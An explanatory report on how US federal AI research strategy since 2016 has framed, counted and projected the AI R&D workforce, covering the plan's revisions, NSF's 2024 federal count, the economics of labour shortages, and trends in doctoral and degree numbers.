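# National AI research workforce needs in the United States since the 2016 strategic plan

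## What the 2016 plan asked about AI researchers, and how later plans changed it

The AI research and development (R&D) workforce of the United States consists of the people who study and develop AI itself, including university scientists who study learning algorithms, engineers in company laboratories who design and train new systems, and specialists in federal agencies. It is far smaller than the group of people who use AI in their jobs. Since 2016, federal science policymakers have asked how many AI researchers the country has, how many it needs, and where the next ones will come from. Officials use the word "pipeline" for the sequence of schooling, degrees, first jobs and migration through which someone becomes an AI researcher.

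These questions entered policy with the first federal strategy for AI research, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). The Council is the White House body that coordinates science policy across executive branch agencies. On 15 June 2016, its new subcommittee on machine learning and AI directed the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) programme to write the plan. NITRD, which coordinates federal computing research, set up a task force chaired by Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, and Jason Matheny, who directed the intelligence agencies' research funding body. The other members came from agencies such as NASA, the National Institutes of Health, the Department of Energy and the National Security Agency.

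The plan's seven strategies are to invest in long-term AI research, develop ways for people and AI to work together, address the ethical, legal and social implications, make AI systems safe and secure, build shared datasets and test environments, measure AI with standards and benchmarks, and better understand the AI R&D workforce.

The federal government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related R&D in 2015. The 2016 plan set priorities for such spending but assigned no money to them. In the covering letter of 13 October 2016, the National Science and Technology Council's NITRD chairs said that agencies would continue to pursue their own priorities within their own missions and budgets. A count of AI researchers would therefore happen only if an agency chose to pay for it. Unlike later plans, the 2016 plan limited its discussion of the workforce to the people who do AI research,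 leaving AI's effect on jobs and the economy to the White House's economists.

### Strategy 7 and its evidence

The subcommittee had asked for a plan that would address "the need to expand and sustain the pipeline of AI R&D talent". That wording presupposes that the country needed more researchers. Strategy 7, titled "Better Understand the National AI R&D Workforce Needs", is worded more cautiously. It has three paragraphs and fills less than a page.

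The workforce section of the 2016 plan assumes that the research in the rest of the plan requires enough people to do it. The task force tied this to international competition, saying that the nations with the strongest presence in AI R&D would take the leading positions in automation and that they would need technical expertise to do so. The task force wrote that "No official AI workforce data currently exist," so the National Science and Technology Council gave no figure for how many researchers would be enough.

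In economics, a shortage exists when employers want more qualified people than they can find at the pay they offer. To establish one, an analyst would look for counts of vacancies and qualified candidates, and several years of pay data. The task force instead relied on four news articles published between May 2015 and April 2016. One in *MIT Technology Review* covered start-ups hoping to profit from a skills gap in deep learning (the many-layered neural networks behind most recent AI), one in *The Wall Street Journal* covered the high demand for AI experts, and one in *The Economist* covered universities struggling to keep their stars as Silicon Valley recruited them. The task force based its expectation that demand would keep rising on the fourth, a *Nature* news piece about a "talent grab".

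Stories like these are decent evidence that some companies were competing hard to hire well-known people. They cannot show how many positions were vacant, or whether a thousand more PhDs would have filled them. The drafters seem to have known this. They use "reportedly" in three consecutive sentences, and the "numerous" reports of an "increased shortage" in Strategy 7 become "some reports" of a "potential growing shortage" two pages later. The plan's introduction also lists rising demand among the task force's assumptions about the future of AI.

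The last paragraph of Strategy 7 lists the studies that would replace the press cuttings. The task force wanted:

- a description of the present AI R&D workforce, including the needs of universities, government and industry;
- an analysis of supply and demand that would help to predict future needs;
- a projection of the pipeline, covering routes through education and the possible retraining of people from other work;
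- an examination of diversity, because earlier research had linked a diverse information technology workforce to better outcomes.

The items depend on one another. Projecting a pipeline requires a baseline, and measuring that baseline requires first deciding who counts as an AI researcher. A computer science professor who publishes on machine learning clearly counts, but Strategy 7 has no rule for harder cases, such as a statistician who spends a third of the year adapting a learning algorithm to medical images.

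### An instruction to study first

The plan closes with two recommendations. The first covers Strategies 1 to 6 and calls for agencies to build a common framework for carrying out the research, with funding programmes if necessary. The second covers only Strategy 7, on the workforce, and calls for a study.

The National Science and Technology Council told NITRD to study "how best to characterize and define" present and future workforce needs, rather than to start with a count. NITRD was to use that work to develop further studies or recommendations. Depending on the results, the "appropriate Federal organizations" should then take steps to create and maintain a healthy workforce. The recommendation does not name these organizations or set a deadline.

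Studying workforce needs before expanding training is a sound approach because training a researcher takes most of a decade, and a government that expands doctoral programmes in response to a hiring boom may produce graduates after the boom has ended. But if employers really were short of people in 2016, each year spent on study delayed the remedy by a year, and the study was easy to put off because it had no budget or deadline.

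The White House released a companion report the same month, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which covered AI in public policy more broadly. Its fourteenth recommendation is similar to Recommendation 2 but more focused on action. It called on the NITRD and machine learning subcommittees, working with the Council's committee on science education, to begin a study of the AI workforce pipeline. The study was meant to develop actions to increase the workforce's size, quality and diversity. The recommendation assumes that the workforce should grow, and it defines the workforce differently from the plan, including specialists and users of AI as well as researchers.

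### The 2019 update

The Trump administration revised the plan in 2018 and 2019. Nearly 50 researchers, societies and other respondents answered a call for comments, and none asked the government to drop any of the seven strategies. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) kept all seven and added an eighth, on partnerships with industry.

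The 2019 update reprints the whole 2016 text of Strategy 7, including the sentence on the lack of official data. It also keeps the same footnotes, so the "numerous recent reports" of a shortage were by then three or four years old. The update has no closing recommendations, so it omits Recommendation 2, NITRD's instruction to study the workforce.

The 2019 update adds new material, mostly about training, before the original text. It cites a federal projection of fast growth in computing jobs and describes universities struggling to meet student demand while losing teachers to companies. A sidebar lists what agencies had done for Strategy 7 since 2016. The Department of Energy had added a track for students of applied mathematics, statistics or computer science to its graduate fellowship in computational science. NSF had begun to favour computational and data-heavy fields in part of its graduate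 fellowships. The Census Bureau was planning to hire data scientists and retrain existing ones. An executive order of February 2019 had also told agencies to consider AI a priority within their existing fellowship and service programmes. These steps may have been sensible, but agencies began them without the study of AI researcher numbers that was supposed to come first.

The 2019 update also widened the group. It said the AI R&D workforce would consist of multidisciplinary teams, with experts in psychology, economics, control theory, ethics, linguistics and philosophy as well as computer scientists. This is a fair description of how AI research happens, but it makes the workforce harder to count, since a linguist on an AI team appears in the statistics as a linguist. The heading of the new text is broader still and includes people who work "alongside" AI systems.

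### The ten lines of effort of 2023

The Biden administration's revision, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), replaced all of the old Strategy 7 text. It dropped the sentence about missing official data in favor of a plainer admission that "much work remains" to define who makes up the "AI workforce" and what those people need to know and do. The term "AI workforce," which is in quotation marks in the original, no longer includes "R&D."

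The new text has ten lines of effort. The table arranges them by the people they concern.

| People concerned | Line of effort | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI workforce as a whole | Describing and evaluating the workforce | Define who belongs to it; gather data on roles, tasks, skills and demographics; repeat the analysis periodically |
| Researchers and university teachers | Supporting higher education staff | Study how to keep enough faculty as some leave for industry, for instance through joint appointments |
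| | Attracting the world's best talent | Help universities, companies and civil society to host foreign students and scholars |
| Teams that build, use or oversee AI | Diverse and multidisciplinary expertise | Research how different fields of study shape AI; widen representation in the federal AI workforce |
| | Ethical, legal and societal implications in education | Support degree programmes and postdoctoral posts that combine technical, ethical and legal knowledge |
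| Pupils, students and workers at large | Instructional material at all levels | Find suitable lessons and teaching methods, from primary school upwards, and train instructors |
| | Training and retraining | Build courses and skills tests for people who use AI at work, and support those whom AI displaces |
| | Regional expertise | Spread training, data and computing power across the country, including rural areas and tribal lands |
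| Government and its partners | Strengthening the federal AI workforce | Research ways to recruit and train staff, including rotations between sectors |
| | Communicating federal priorities | Explain the government's workforce needs to companies, universities and the public |

Only the first line continues the 2016 inquiry, and it is more practical. The National Science and Technology Council suggested giving employers incentives to collect better data, merging existing datasets and modernising a labour database. It also cited the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act, which authorised NSF to study the computing power, datasets, curricula, faculty, graduate students and funding of universities that do high-impact AI research. Such a study could show what a productive AI department needs, but it would not count researchers in companies, where much of the field works.

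Two more lines, on university staff and on foreign talent, deal mainly with researchers. The other seven extend well beyond them, to schoolchildren, displaced workers and civil servants. The heading of Strategy 7 never changed, but its one-sentence summary broadened in the same way. In 2016 the aim was to help ensure that "sufficient AI experts are available". In 2019 it became an "AI-ready workforce". The 2023 summary added the "education and fluency needed to effectively interact with AI systems", which applies to office workers who use chatbots as well as to scientists.

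There is a reasonable case for each addition. Far more Americans will use AI than will ever do research on it, and a research plan is one of the few documents in which agencies can coordinate. But "the AI workforce" no longer refers to one set of people. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticises American policy in general for the same problem. CSET's *U.S. AI Workforce Policy Recommendations* describes a piecemeal approach based on inconsistent definitions, with some policymakers thinking of elite doctorates and immigration and others of school science. CSET's own definition is broad and covers both technical and non-technical occupations. That suits education policy, but a planner who wants to know whether the country has enough researchers would still have to count them separately.

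### The unfinished rewrite of 2025

In April 2025 the second Trump administration began to replace the 2023 update. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), which NITRD's office issued on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), invited the public to suggest how the government could rewrite the previous administration's plan for the next three to five years. Its example topics include new hardware, mathematical foundations, national security and robotics. The last topic listed is research on AI systems and education "supporting American workers and improving workforce productivity". The notice does not mention the number or supply of AI researchers. NITRD posted 333 responses to it.

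In July 2025, before any new research plan appeared, the White House published a broader policy document, *America's AI Action Plan*. Two of its sections concern the workforce, but neither is specifically about AI researchers. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text under the title *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

"Empower American Workers in the Age of AI" is about people whose jobs AI may change. It directs agencies to use existing education and training funds to teach AI skills, the Treasury to clarify when employers can reimburse AI training tax-free, and the Labor Department to pay for rapid retraining of people who lose their jobs to AI. It also provides for an AI Workforce Research Hub in the Labor Department to publish recurring analyses and plan for different degrees of disruption. The Hub is the closest thing in the document to the standing study that Strategy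 7 lacked, but it would study how AI affects employment outside AI research, which the 2016 task force had expressly left out when it asked how many people AI research needed.

"Train a Skilled Workforce for AI Infrastructure" covers electricians, heating and cooling technicians and others who build and run data centres. The Labor and Commerce departments are to identify the priority occupations and develop skill frameworks for them, and employers are to help design the courses. The section addresses researchers only at the end, where it directs the Department of Energy to expand hands-on research training for students and educators at its national laboratories. Elsewhere, the plan orders the Defense Department to identify the talent it needs to use AI at scale, which amounts to a small workforce study of AI users rather than researchers.

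The Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed progress on the 103 recommendations in America's AI Action Plan as of 27 August 2026. It counted seven as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, but the public record was too thin to verify the other 33 (*America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026). The Labor Department had issued an AI literacy framework, opened a website for AI apprenticeships and announced about $50 million in retraining grants. The Center found much less evidence that workers had received training yet.

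The same Action Plan directs OSTP to publish a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The subjects it lists for that plan include new approaches to AI and research on interpretability, control and robustness, but not the AI R&D workforce. No such plan appears to have come out by December 2026, so there is no new text on the workforce to compare. NITRD's page of public responses describes the plan in the future tense, and the Wilson Center's August 2026 review does not mention one.

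The 2023 text remains the latest version of Strategy 7 in the series that began in 2016. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), an OSTP document dated August 2026, is easy to confuse with that series but separate from it. It concerns defence and homeland security, and fulfils a legal duty to follow each National Security Strategy with one on science. The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026) reported that OSTP and the National Security Council also intend to coordinate more detailed strategies for the technologies it lists, including AI. Those would belong to the security strategy, not the 2016 series.

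## How an AI workforce is counted and its needs projected

AI researchers are hard to count because official statistics have no category for them. The Labor Department's Standard Occupational Classification, the list of job categories behind most American employment figures, has no entry for AI. The closest is "data scientists", added in 2018 with a description that mentions machine learning. But plenty of data scientists do no AI work, and many people who build AI systems are counted as computer scientists, statisticians or engineers. University records have a similar weakness, because many students of AI take a computer science degree and specialise within it. AI fits badly into classifications of scientific fields or industries because, as *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (Orrell, 2025) observes, it is neither a well-defined field nor a distinct industry.

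### Five ways to count

Researchers have found several ways to estimate the AI workforce without a dedicated job category, and NSF described some of the main American estimates in a 2024 report to Congress. The broadest estimates use proxy occupations, existing job categories that stand in for the missing one. In 2021, researchers at CSET searched a federal database of job descriptions for AI-related keywords, then used a Census Bureau survey to count everyone in the matching occupations. Their definition covers people who could work on an AI product after minor training, so the count measures capacity and includes software engineers who have never trained a model.

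In 2023, Andrew Green and Lucas Lamby of the OECD estimated how many people in each occupation were AI workers. They calculated the share of an occupation's job postings that listed at least one AI skill and applied that share to everyone in the occupation. If 5% of postings for statisticians listed such a skill, 5% of statisticians would count as AI workers. This method assumes that vacancies resemble existing jobs. When demand for AI skills is rising, those skills are more common in postings than in existing jobs, so the estimate is too high. Employers who need AI skills but don't list them in postings lower the estimate.

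Job postings are also used as a measure on their own. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, uses data from the company Lightcast to track the share of postings that list an AI skill. These figures are available quickly, but they measure recruitment, not the size of the workforce. One advertisement may fill ten jobs or none, and a worker who changes companies leaves a vacancy without adding anyone to the workforce. Lightcast also collects online career profiles, which describe people who already have jobs. Their coverage depends on who keeps a profile and what they include, and none of the national estimates in NSF's comparison relies on them.

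Counting degrees shows how many people enter the field each year, but gives little indication of how many are already in it. The count also depends heavily on which records are used. In the 2021–22 academic year, universities with a confirmed AI doctoral programme reported 37 AI doctorates to the Education Department. The Taulbee Survey, which asks North American computing departments about their graduates, found 436 new PhDs with a speciality in AI or machine learning in 2022. The official system misses most of these because it records a student's major but not their speciality. Neither source counts a physicist who moves into AI after graduating.

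Authorship of papers comes closest to identifying researchers. Julia Lane, an economist at New York University, starts with everyone who has had a paper accepted at a main AI conference. She maps who wrote which papers, then gives other work a score between 0 and 1 based on how closely its authors resemble the conference group. Because authors tend to stay in the field, this method is less likely to go out of date than keyword searches, which are affected by changes in AI vocabulary.

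The method misses company researchers who do not publish, and Lane acknowledged that author lists leave out many people whose ideas and work go uncredited. Paper counts can also mislead. At the 2024 workshop behind Orrell's volume, Nestor Maslej of the AI Index noted that AI publications had recently fallen while innovation seemed to be increasing.

| Method | Who or what the figure covers | Published estimate |
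|---|---|---|
| Proxy occupations (CSET) | Everyone in occupations that do, or could do, any part of AI development | 14 million US workers, or 9%, in 2019 |
| Proxy occupations, technical only (CSET) | Everyone in the most technical of those occupations | 4.8 million US workers, or 3%, in 2019 |
| Share of each occupation (OECD) | Workers with at least one AI skill | 0.36% of US workers in 2019 |
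| Job postings (AI Index) | Advertisements that list at least one AI skill | 2% of US postings in 2022 |
| Degrees (Education Department) | AI doctorates from confirmed programmes | 37 in 2021–22 |
| Degrees (Taulbee Survey) | Computing PhDs with an AI speciality, North America | 436 in 2022 |
| Authorship (Lane) | AI papers worldwide; no US headcount | 567,740 papers, 2010–2022 |

CSET's broad figure of 14 million people, or 9% of American workers, is 25 times the OECD's figure of 0.36% for the same year. At that ratio, the OECD's share is roughly 560,000 people. Most of the difference comes from the definitions, since CSET counted people who could do AI work and the OECD tried to count those whose jobs call for it. Even 560,000 is far too high for the AI R&D workforce, because someone who uses a standard machine learning tool to forecast sales has an AI skill but does no research on AI.

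### The federal count of 2024

In the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, Congress ordered a count of the government's AI staff to find out whether agencies needed a scholarship programme to recruit more. The law gave NSF one year to do the work, which it completed in 2024 with the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency.

NSF defined the federal AI workforce as all federal workers who have or use AI knowledge, skills or abilities, or who carry out AI tasks, whatever their job title or degree. It then applied three of the methods above. It used federal occupational categories as a rough proxy and Lightcast's career profiles to describe people's backgrounds. Most AI-skilled staff had at least a bachelor's degree, commonly in engineering, computing, mathematics or business.

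NSF calculated the headcount by estimating the AI share of each occupation. It searched about 800,000 announcements on the government's jobs website from January 2022 to October 2023 for terms such as "neural network" and "machine learning". It then multiplied the share of each occupation's announcements that matched by the number of people employed in that occupation in March 2023. The share was 46% for data scientists, 11% for computer scientists and just over 1% for IT managers. But the government had only 322 data scientists and more than 93,000 people in IT management, so IT management had the most AI workers, an estimated 1,287.

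The civilian total was 7,434. NSF extrapolated from the civilian share to add 3,010 military and intelligence staff, whose jobs rarely appear on the website. The combined total of 10,444 is the basis for its headline figure of at least 10,000. A second calculation gave 16,809. When NSF added data, software and general computing terms to the search, the total rose to about 88,000.

NSF described these numbers as approximations. The search had the same weaknesses as the OECD's method, and about a tenth of the matching announcements had been cancelled.

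A more precise count would still not answer Strategy 7 of the 2016 plan, which concerned people across the country who do research on AI. NSF counted federal workers who use or build it. Its definition can include an official who assesses AI products before an agency buys them, but it excludes professors who design learning algorithms and everyone at company laboratories. NSF also estimated that about 5,700 AI professionals worked at federally funded research centres, which outside organisations run for the government. This group probably includes more researchers, since some of the centres are national laboratories, but NSF did not separate researchers from other AI staff.

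### From headcount to hiring

To project future needs, NSF used two scenarios for workforce growth. The moderate scenario assumes 17.6% growth over five years, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projection for data scientists across the whole economy. The accelerated scenario assumes the workforce doubles in five years. NSF called both scenarios hypothetical, and neither comes from agencies' plans or budgets.

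For example, a workforce of 10,000 that grew 17.6% in five years would add 1,760 posts, or about 350 a year. If it doubled instead, it would add 2,000 a year. Agencies must also replace people who leave, and NSF estimated from personnel records that about 5% of AI staff leave each year. In 2028, agencies would need about 590 replacements in a workforce of 11,760, or 1,000 in a workforce of 20,000. Total hiring that year would be about 940 under moderate growth and 3,000 under doubling.

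NSF's totals are lower at the bottom of the range because they exclude the military. Working back from them gives a starting civilian workforce of about 7,600 and the following breakdown.

| Civilian hires in 2028, from the lower headcount | Moderate growth | Accelerated growth |
|---|---|---|
| New posts | about 270 | about 1,530 |
| Replacements for leavers | about 460 | about 780 |
| NSF's total | 726 | 2,304 |

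Starting from the higher headcount, NSF projected 1,082 hires under moderate growth and 3,437 under accelerated growth. Its rounded ranges are 730 to 1,100 hires for moderate growth and 2,300 to 3,400 for accelerated growth.

Replacements make up more than 60% of hiring in the moderate scenario, so the result depends heavily on the rate at which workers leave. NSF measured that rate in 2022 and early 2023, before the large changes to the federal workforce in 2025. Agencies were already hiring about 600 civilian AI workers a year, excluding intelligence staff, so the lowest projection is only a modest increase.

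NSF's figures for 2033 appear to contain a mistake. NSF assumed that the workforce would grow by the same number of posts each year, which would put the lowest projection for 2033 at about 790 hires. The published figure is 1,063, which matches the other assumptions only if NSF counted that year's growth twice.

### Universities and the scholarship programme

NSF expected recent graduates to fill about half of the vacancies, or between 393 and 586 posts in 2028 under moderate growth. To estimate supply, it projected that about 6,600 US citizens and permanent residents would graduate that year with AI-related degrees. It then assumed that 5% would enter government, the share of computer science degree holders who worked there in 2022. That gives 329 people:

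| Degree | Graduates expected to enter government | Needed under moderate growth |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 244 | 130–193 |
| Master's | 70 | 188–281 |
| Doctorate | 15 | 75–112 |

The government would therefore have enough bachelor's graduates but too few people with higher degrees. This is mainly a recruitment problem, because most of the 1,400 or so master's graduates and 300 or so PhDs that NSF expected to be eligible in 2028 would work elsewhere. Under accelerated growth, however, federal agencies would need 237 to 354 new PhDs, which is about the entire eligible supply.

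Some of the inputs are based on little data. NSF assumed, from interviews with two universities, that a quarter of computer science students choose an AI concentration where their university offers one. It based the mix of degrees needed on the degrees held by the few hundred people in the government's data science occupation.

NSF found 169 AI programmes, including minors and concentrations, at 118 institutions at the beginning of 2024. Universities with the highest level of research activity, about 3% of American institutions, offered 54% of them. No historically Black college or university offered an AI degree or certificate, though two had a minor or concentration. Where the programmes are matters for federal recruitment because several of the less research-intensive universities told NSF that their students liked the idea of government work, while two of the five leading research universities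 it interviewed sent few or no graduates into government.

Universities' main obstacle to expansion was hiring and keeping teaching staff, which 65 of 117 responses mentioned. Another 44 mentioned developing courses, and 39 mentioned access to computing equipment. Scholarships do little to relieve a shortage of teachers in the short term, so NSF also recommended fellowships for future academics and money for universities to build up their teaching.

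NSF concluded that the government needed an AI scholarship-for-service programme, which funds students who then work for the government for at least as long as the scholarship lasted. It proposed to copy CyberCorps, a cybersecurity programme that had enrolled 5,573 students since 2001. The first year would cover AI and cybersecurity together, and later years would extend to AI in general and its use in other fields.

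Defense One (2025) reported that, before NSF could expand the CyberCorps model, agencies including NASA began cancelling job offers in February 2025 to students whose training the government had paid for. Graduates who don't find a qualifying job within 18 months must repay the money. CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs* described plans for a "mass deferment" of that obligation, and an OPM spokesperson told MeriTalk that no one had yet had to begin repayment. In its projections, NSF had assumed that agencies would hire the skilled people they needed.

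NSF widened CyberCorps to include AI and renamed it CyberAICorps rather than create a separate AI programme, according to NSF's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*. Students on its AI route take at least four AI courses and two in cybersecurity, and learn to protect AI systems. Scholars receive $27,000 or $37,000 a year on top of tuition, according to NSF's *FAQ*. In July 2026 NSF announced the first awards, to 14 universities. The programme thus resembles the first year of the 2024 plan, and its scholarships are not open to students who want to study AI without cybersecurity.

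### Business surveys, job projections and the data of 2026

Companies fund much of the country's AI research, and NSF's statistics branch, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), surveys them with the Census Bureau. In NCSES's *Artificial Intelligence in the Business Sector*, 1% of businesses with employees reported performing or funding AI R&D in 2021, compared with 21% of software publishers. These figures count firms, so a start-up with two researchers carries the same weight as a company with two thousand. Among active firms with at least ten employees, the 12% with 250 or more carried out 89% of the AI R&D by value.

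Spending figures avoid that problem but are an unreliable guide to the number of researchers. NCSES found that firms with at least ten employees funded $29 billion of AI R&D in the United States in 2021. The National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026) put business AI R&D at $65 billion in 2023. The number of researchers may not have doubled along with spending, because AI research budgets also pay for computing power and rising salaries.

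Federal job projections look more useful for planning, and both later versions of the strategic plan quoted one for computing jobs. The 2019 plan cited growth of 19% from 2016 to 2026, and the 2023 plan cited 22% from 2020 to 2030. Neither has a final result yet. Employment in CSET's most technical group of AI-related occupations rose by 26% between 2015 and 2019 alone, according to figures NSF compiled, which is much faster than the first projection implied. This suggests that 19% was too low but does not prove it, because the two groups of occupations are not identical. Such projections estimate how many jobs employers will offer, which may differ from the number of researchers a national research programme needs.

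By 2026 the government had better data on related subjects than on the AI R&D workforce itself. The National Science Board counted 37 million workers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics in 2024, about a quarter of all American workers. Its main findings on AI cover spending and patents but don't include a count of researchers. The Defense Department defined five AI job roles in 2023 and began the slow work of labelling its posts by role. OPM issued guidance on classifying AI jobs in 2024. NSF expected such labels to produce more reliable figures, but only for federal staff.

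A national count would probably have to combine existing records. Some participants in the workshop Orrell described want to identify AI researchers from their publications, conferences and grants, then use state employment records to see where they work. This would find people who move from a university to a company and stop publishing, but it would miss those who never published or held a grant. It could also be more current than the official data on doctorates and employment, which Lane noted can lag by two or more years. In 2025 the workshop's organisers were still calling for a new institution to do the work.

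## Why AI researchers are scarce, and how they are trained and recruited

Because there is no count of AI researchers, the best evidence of a shortage is what employers pay, how long their jobs stay unfilled and how readily they hire new graduates. Economists worked out how to interpret this evidence in the 1950s, when American officials feared that the country had too few engineers to match the Soviet Union.

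### What would show a shortage

In a simple market, employers who cannot fill their posts raise pay, which ends the shortage by attracting workers and leading some employers to manage with fewer. Vacancies for engineers and scientists in the 1950s lasted for years. Arrow and Capron (1959), in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, attributed this to demand that kept growing while pay was still catching up with earlier growth, which they called a dynamic shortage. Such a shortage lasts longer when employers adjust pay slowly, for example because many staff have long contracts (Köllő, Nagy and Tóth, *How to Define Labour Shortage*).

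Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, worked out the mathematics. For a single kind of researcher it reduces to one equation. Let X be the number of unfilled posts and e the number of extra researchers employers want each year at unchanged pay. Employers raise pay by k dollars a year for each unfilled post, and each extra dollar of pay closes the gap by s posts. Then:

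yearly change in X = e − (s × k × X)

The shortage stops growing when X reaches e ÷ (s × k). From then on, pay rises by e ÷ s every year.

Suppose that employers want 100 more researchers each year, that a $10,000 rise in pay narrows the gap by 50 posts, and that employers raise pay by $200 a year for each unfilled post. The shortage settles at 100 posts, and pay climbs by $20,000 a year. If employers raised pay by twice as much for each unfilled post, the shortage would settle at 50 posts, but pay would still climb by $20,000 a year. A shortage can therefore persist while pay rises, as long as demand keeps growing. Arrow also found that pay rises in related specialities where demand has not grown, because workers leave them for the better-paid field.

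The practical test of a shortage is whether pay rises faster than in comparable jobs, year after year, while posts stay empty. In 1957, David Blank and George Stigler compared engineers' pay with other workers' and found no significant shortage. They also rejected calling a country "short" of engineers because it has too few to reach some national goal, since nobody could say how many would be enough. The 2016 plan's concern about American leadership in AI was largely about this second kind of shortage.

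Michael Teitelbaum, a researcher at Harvard Law School, is sceptical of such alarms. His *Falling Behind?* describes five episodes since the Second World War in which Americans feared a shortage of scientists and engineers. *Are U.S. scientists and engineers in short supply?*, a review by Ivanchev (2019), says each followed the same course over one or two decades. Government or industry leaders exaggerated a shortage, and politicians responded with research funding and more visas. The new scientists then arrived as demand faded, and their poor prospects discouraged the next generation of students, which led to another alarm. Teitelbaum recommends gradual expansion, guided by politically independent bodies such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

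He relies mainly on historical cases, so his work is a warning about how governments respond, not a measurement of any one field. According to a Portland Press Herald article that makes the same argument, there may still be too few specialists in fashionable fields and in places such as Silicon Valley. AI research is fashionable and concentrated in such places.

### Elite researchers and ordinary graduates

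Pay for the most sought-after AI researchers fits Arrow and Capron's account. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) contrasted company offers with the stipends of about $40,000 a year that doctoral students live on for up to seven years. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. His statement is weak evidence about researchers' pay in general, because he is a competitor describing offers to a few people. A company may also pay such sums for someone's record or knowledge of a rival's methods, which a new doctoral programme could not supply.

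Vacancies are harder to check because the Bureau of Labor Statistics does not publish them by occupation, but unemployment gives some indication. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its Taulbee Survey, covers people who earned computing doctorates in the United States in 2025. Departments knew the employment status of 1,515 of these graduates, of whom only 11 were unemployed. They did not know what had happened to another 578.

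The entry-level market for people with a first degree in computing has slowed, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, links this to the automation of coding tasks. Employment among the youngest software developers has fallen since 2024, although AI hiring overall has grown. Meanwhile, universities awarded a record number of computing degrees to students who had enrolled during the boom of the early 2020s. This looks much like the last stage of Teitelbaum's cycle.

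So a company can have trouble hiring an experienced researcher in the same city where computing graduates struggle to find work. Awarding more bachelor's degrees in computing would do little to help the company in the short run, and it would make it even harder for the graduates to find jobs.

Universities and government agencies also face what economists call a controlled-price shortage. They cannot or will not pay the market salary, so their posts could stay empty even if the country had plenty of AI researchers.

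### The pipeline in 2026

Fewer students are entering computing, while the number of graduates is at or near its peak. Stanford HAI reported that undergraduate computer science enrolment at four-year universities fell 11% between 2024 and 2025. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* found a similar fall of 12.9% in new computer science undergraduates at departments that have reported consistently since 2020. But the association also found that new enrolment in computer science and related computing subjects rose 1.2% across a different group of 95 departments. Students may be moving between computing subjects as well as leaving them, although the two samples differ too much to be sure.

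| Level, all computing subjects | New students, 2024 to 2025 | Degrees awarded, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | up 1.2% | up 11.9%, to 45,932 |
| Master's | down 15.0% | down 4.4%, to 27,515 |
| Doctorate | down 12.8% | up 14.4%, to 2,048 |

Degrees and enrolment can move in opposite directions because degrees follow enrolment by several years. The same delay affects figures on AI. Stanford HAI counted 17% more master's graduates in AI software subjects in 2024 than in 2023 and took this as a sign of continued demand. Those students had chosen their courses before the recent decline in enrolment, so the increase cannot show what students want now.

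The number of doctoral students appears to be limited by places rather than interest. In the 63 departments with continuous records, applications from abroad rose by 88% between 2022 and 2025, and applications from within the country rose by 44%, but the number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025. Applications overstate the number of candidates because one person may apply to many departments, but these figures show no sign of a shortage.

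Money is part of the reason AI researchers are scarce. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Has the Graduate School Collapse Begun?* describes universities shrinking their doctoral classes, which cost them money, while visa policy makes foreign students wary. Slashdot's *Research Universities Are Admitting Fewer PhDs, a Bad Sign For Science* reproduces a New York Times report that more than 50 leading research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students for autumn 2026, partly because federal funding had become unpredictable. That figure covers all subjects, so the change in AI may be larger or smaller.

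A doctorate takes about five or six years, so the number of new PhDs reflects demand from years earlier. Someone who received a doctorate in 2025 probably applied around 2019, well before ChatGPT appeared. The students whom departments turned away in 2025 would have graduated in the early 2030s, when the Computing Research Association expects the number of new PhDs to fall. This delay produces what economists call a cobweb cycle, in which high pay attracts students, they graduate together and depress pay, and low pay then discourages the next students. In AI, the expected fall has a partly different cause, because universities are cutting places while applications are still rising.

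### First jobs, and who trains the next cohort

The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% by 2020. It reached 77% in 2022 and has since fallen to 65%, according to Stanford HAI, whose counts cover the United States and Canada.

| Year of doctorate | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
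| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 4 | 67% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

The table leaves out graduates who were self-employed, unemployed or in other situations. Including them lowers the industry share for 2024 to about 63%.

The table shows 80 more AI PhDs in 2024 than in 2022, with 66 more going into academia and only eight more into industry. Stanford HAI sees this as evidence against a "brain drain" from universities. It also casts some doubt on the idea that companies will hire every AI PhD they can find. Companies may have become more selective about new graduates while bidding heavily for proven researchers, or more graduates may have wanted academic posts. The counts do not distinguish between these explanations.

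The swing towards academia may already have ended. The share of new computing PhDs of all specialities from American universities going into industry rose from 54.8% in 2024 to 61.4% in 2025, while the share going into academia fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. The Computing Research Association has not split the 2025 figures by speciality.

Companies also recruit AI faculty from universities. By a count published in 2023, this recruitment had grown eightfold since 2006, far faster than the number of computer science research faculty. Pay and computing power both attract faculty to industry: in 2021, industry's image recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those from universities. When a professor moves to a company, the university loses someone to supervise students, though the professor remains in the national AI R&D workforce and may do better research there.

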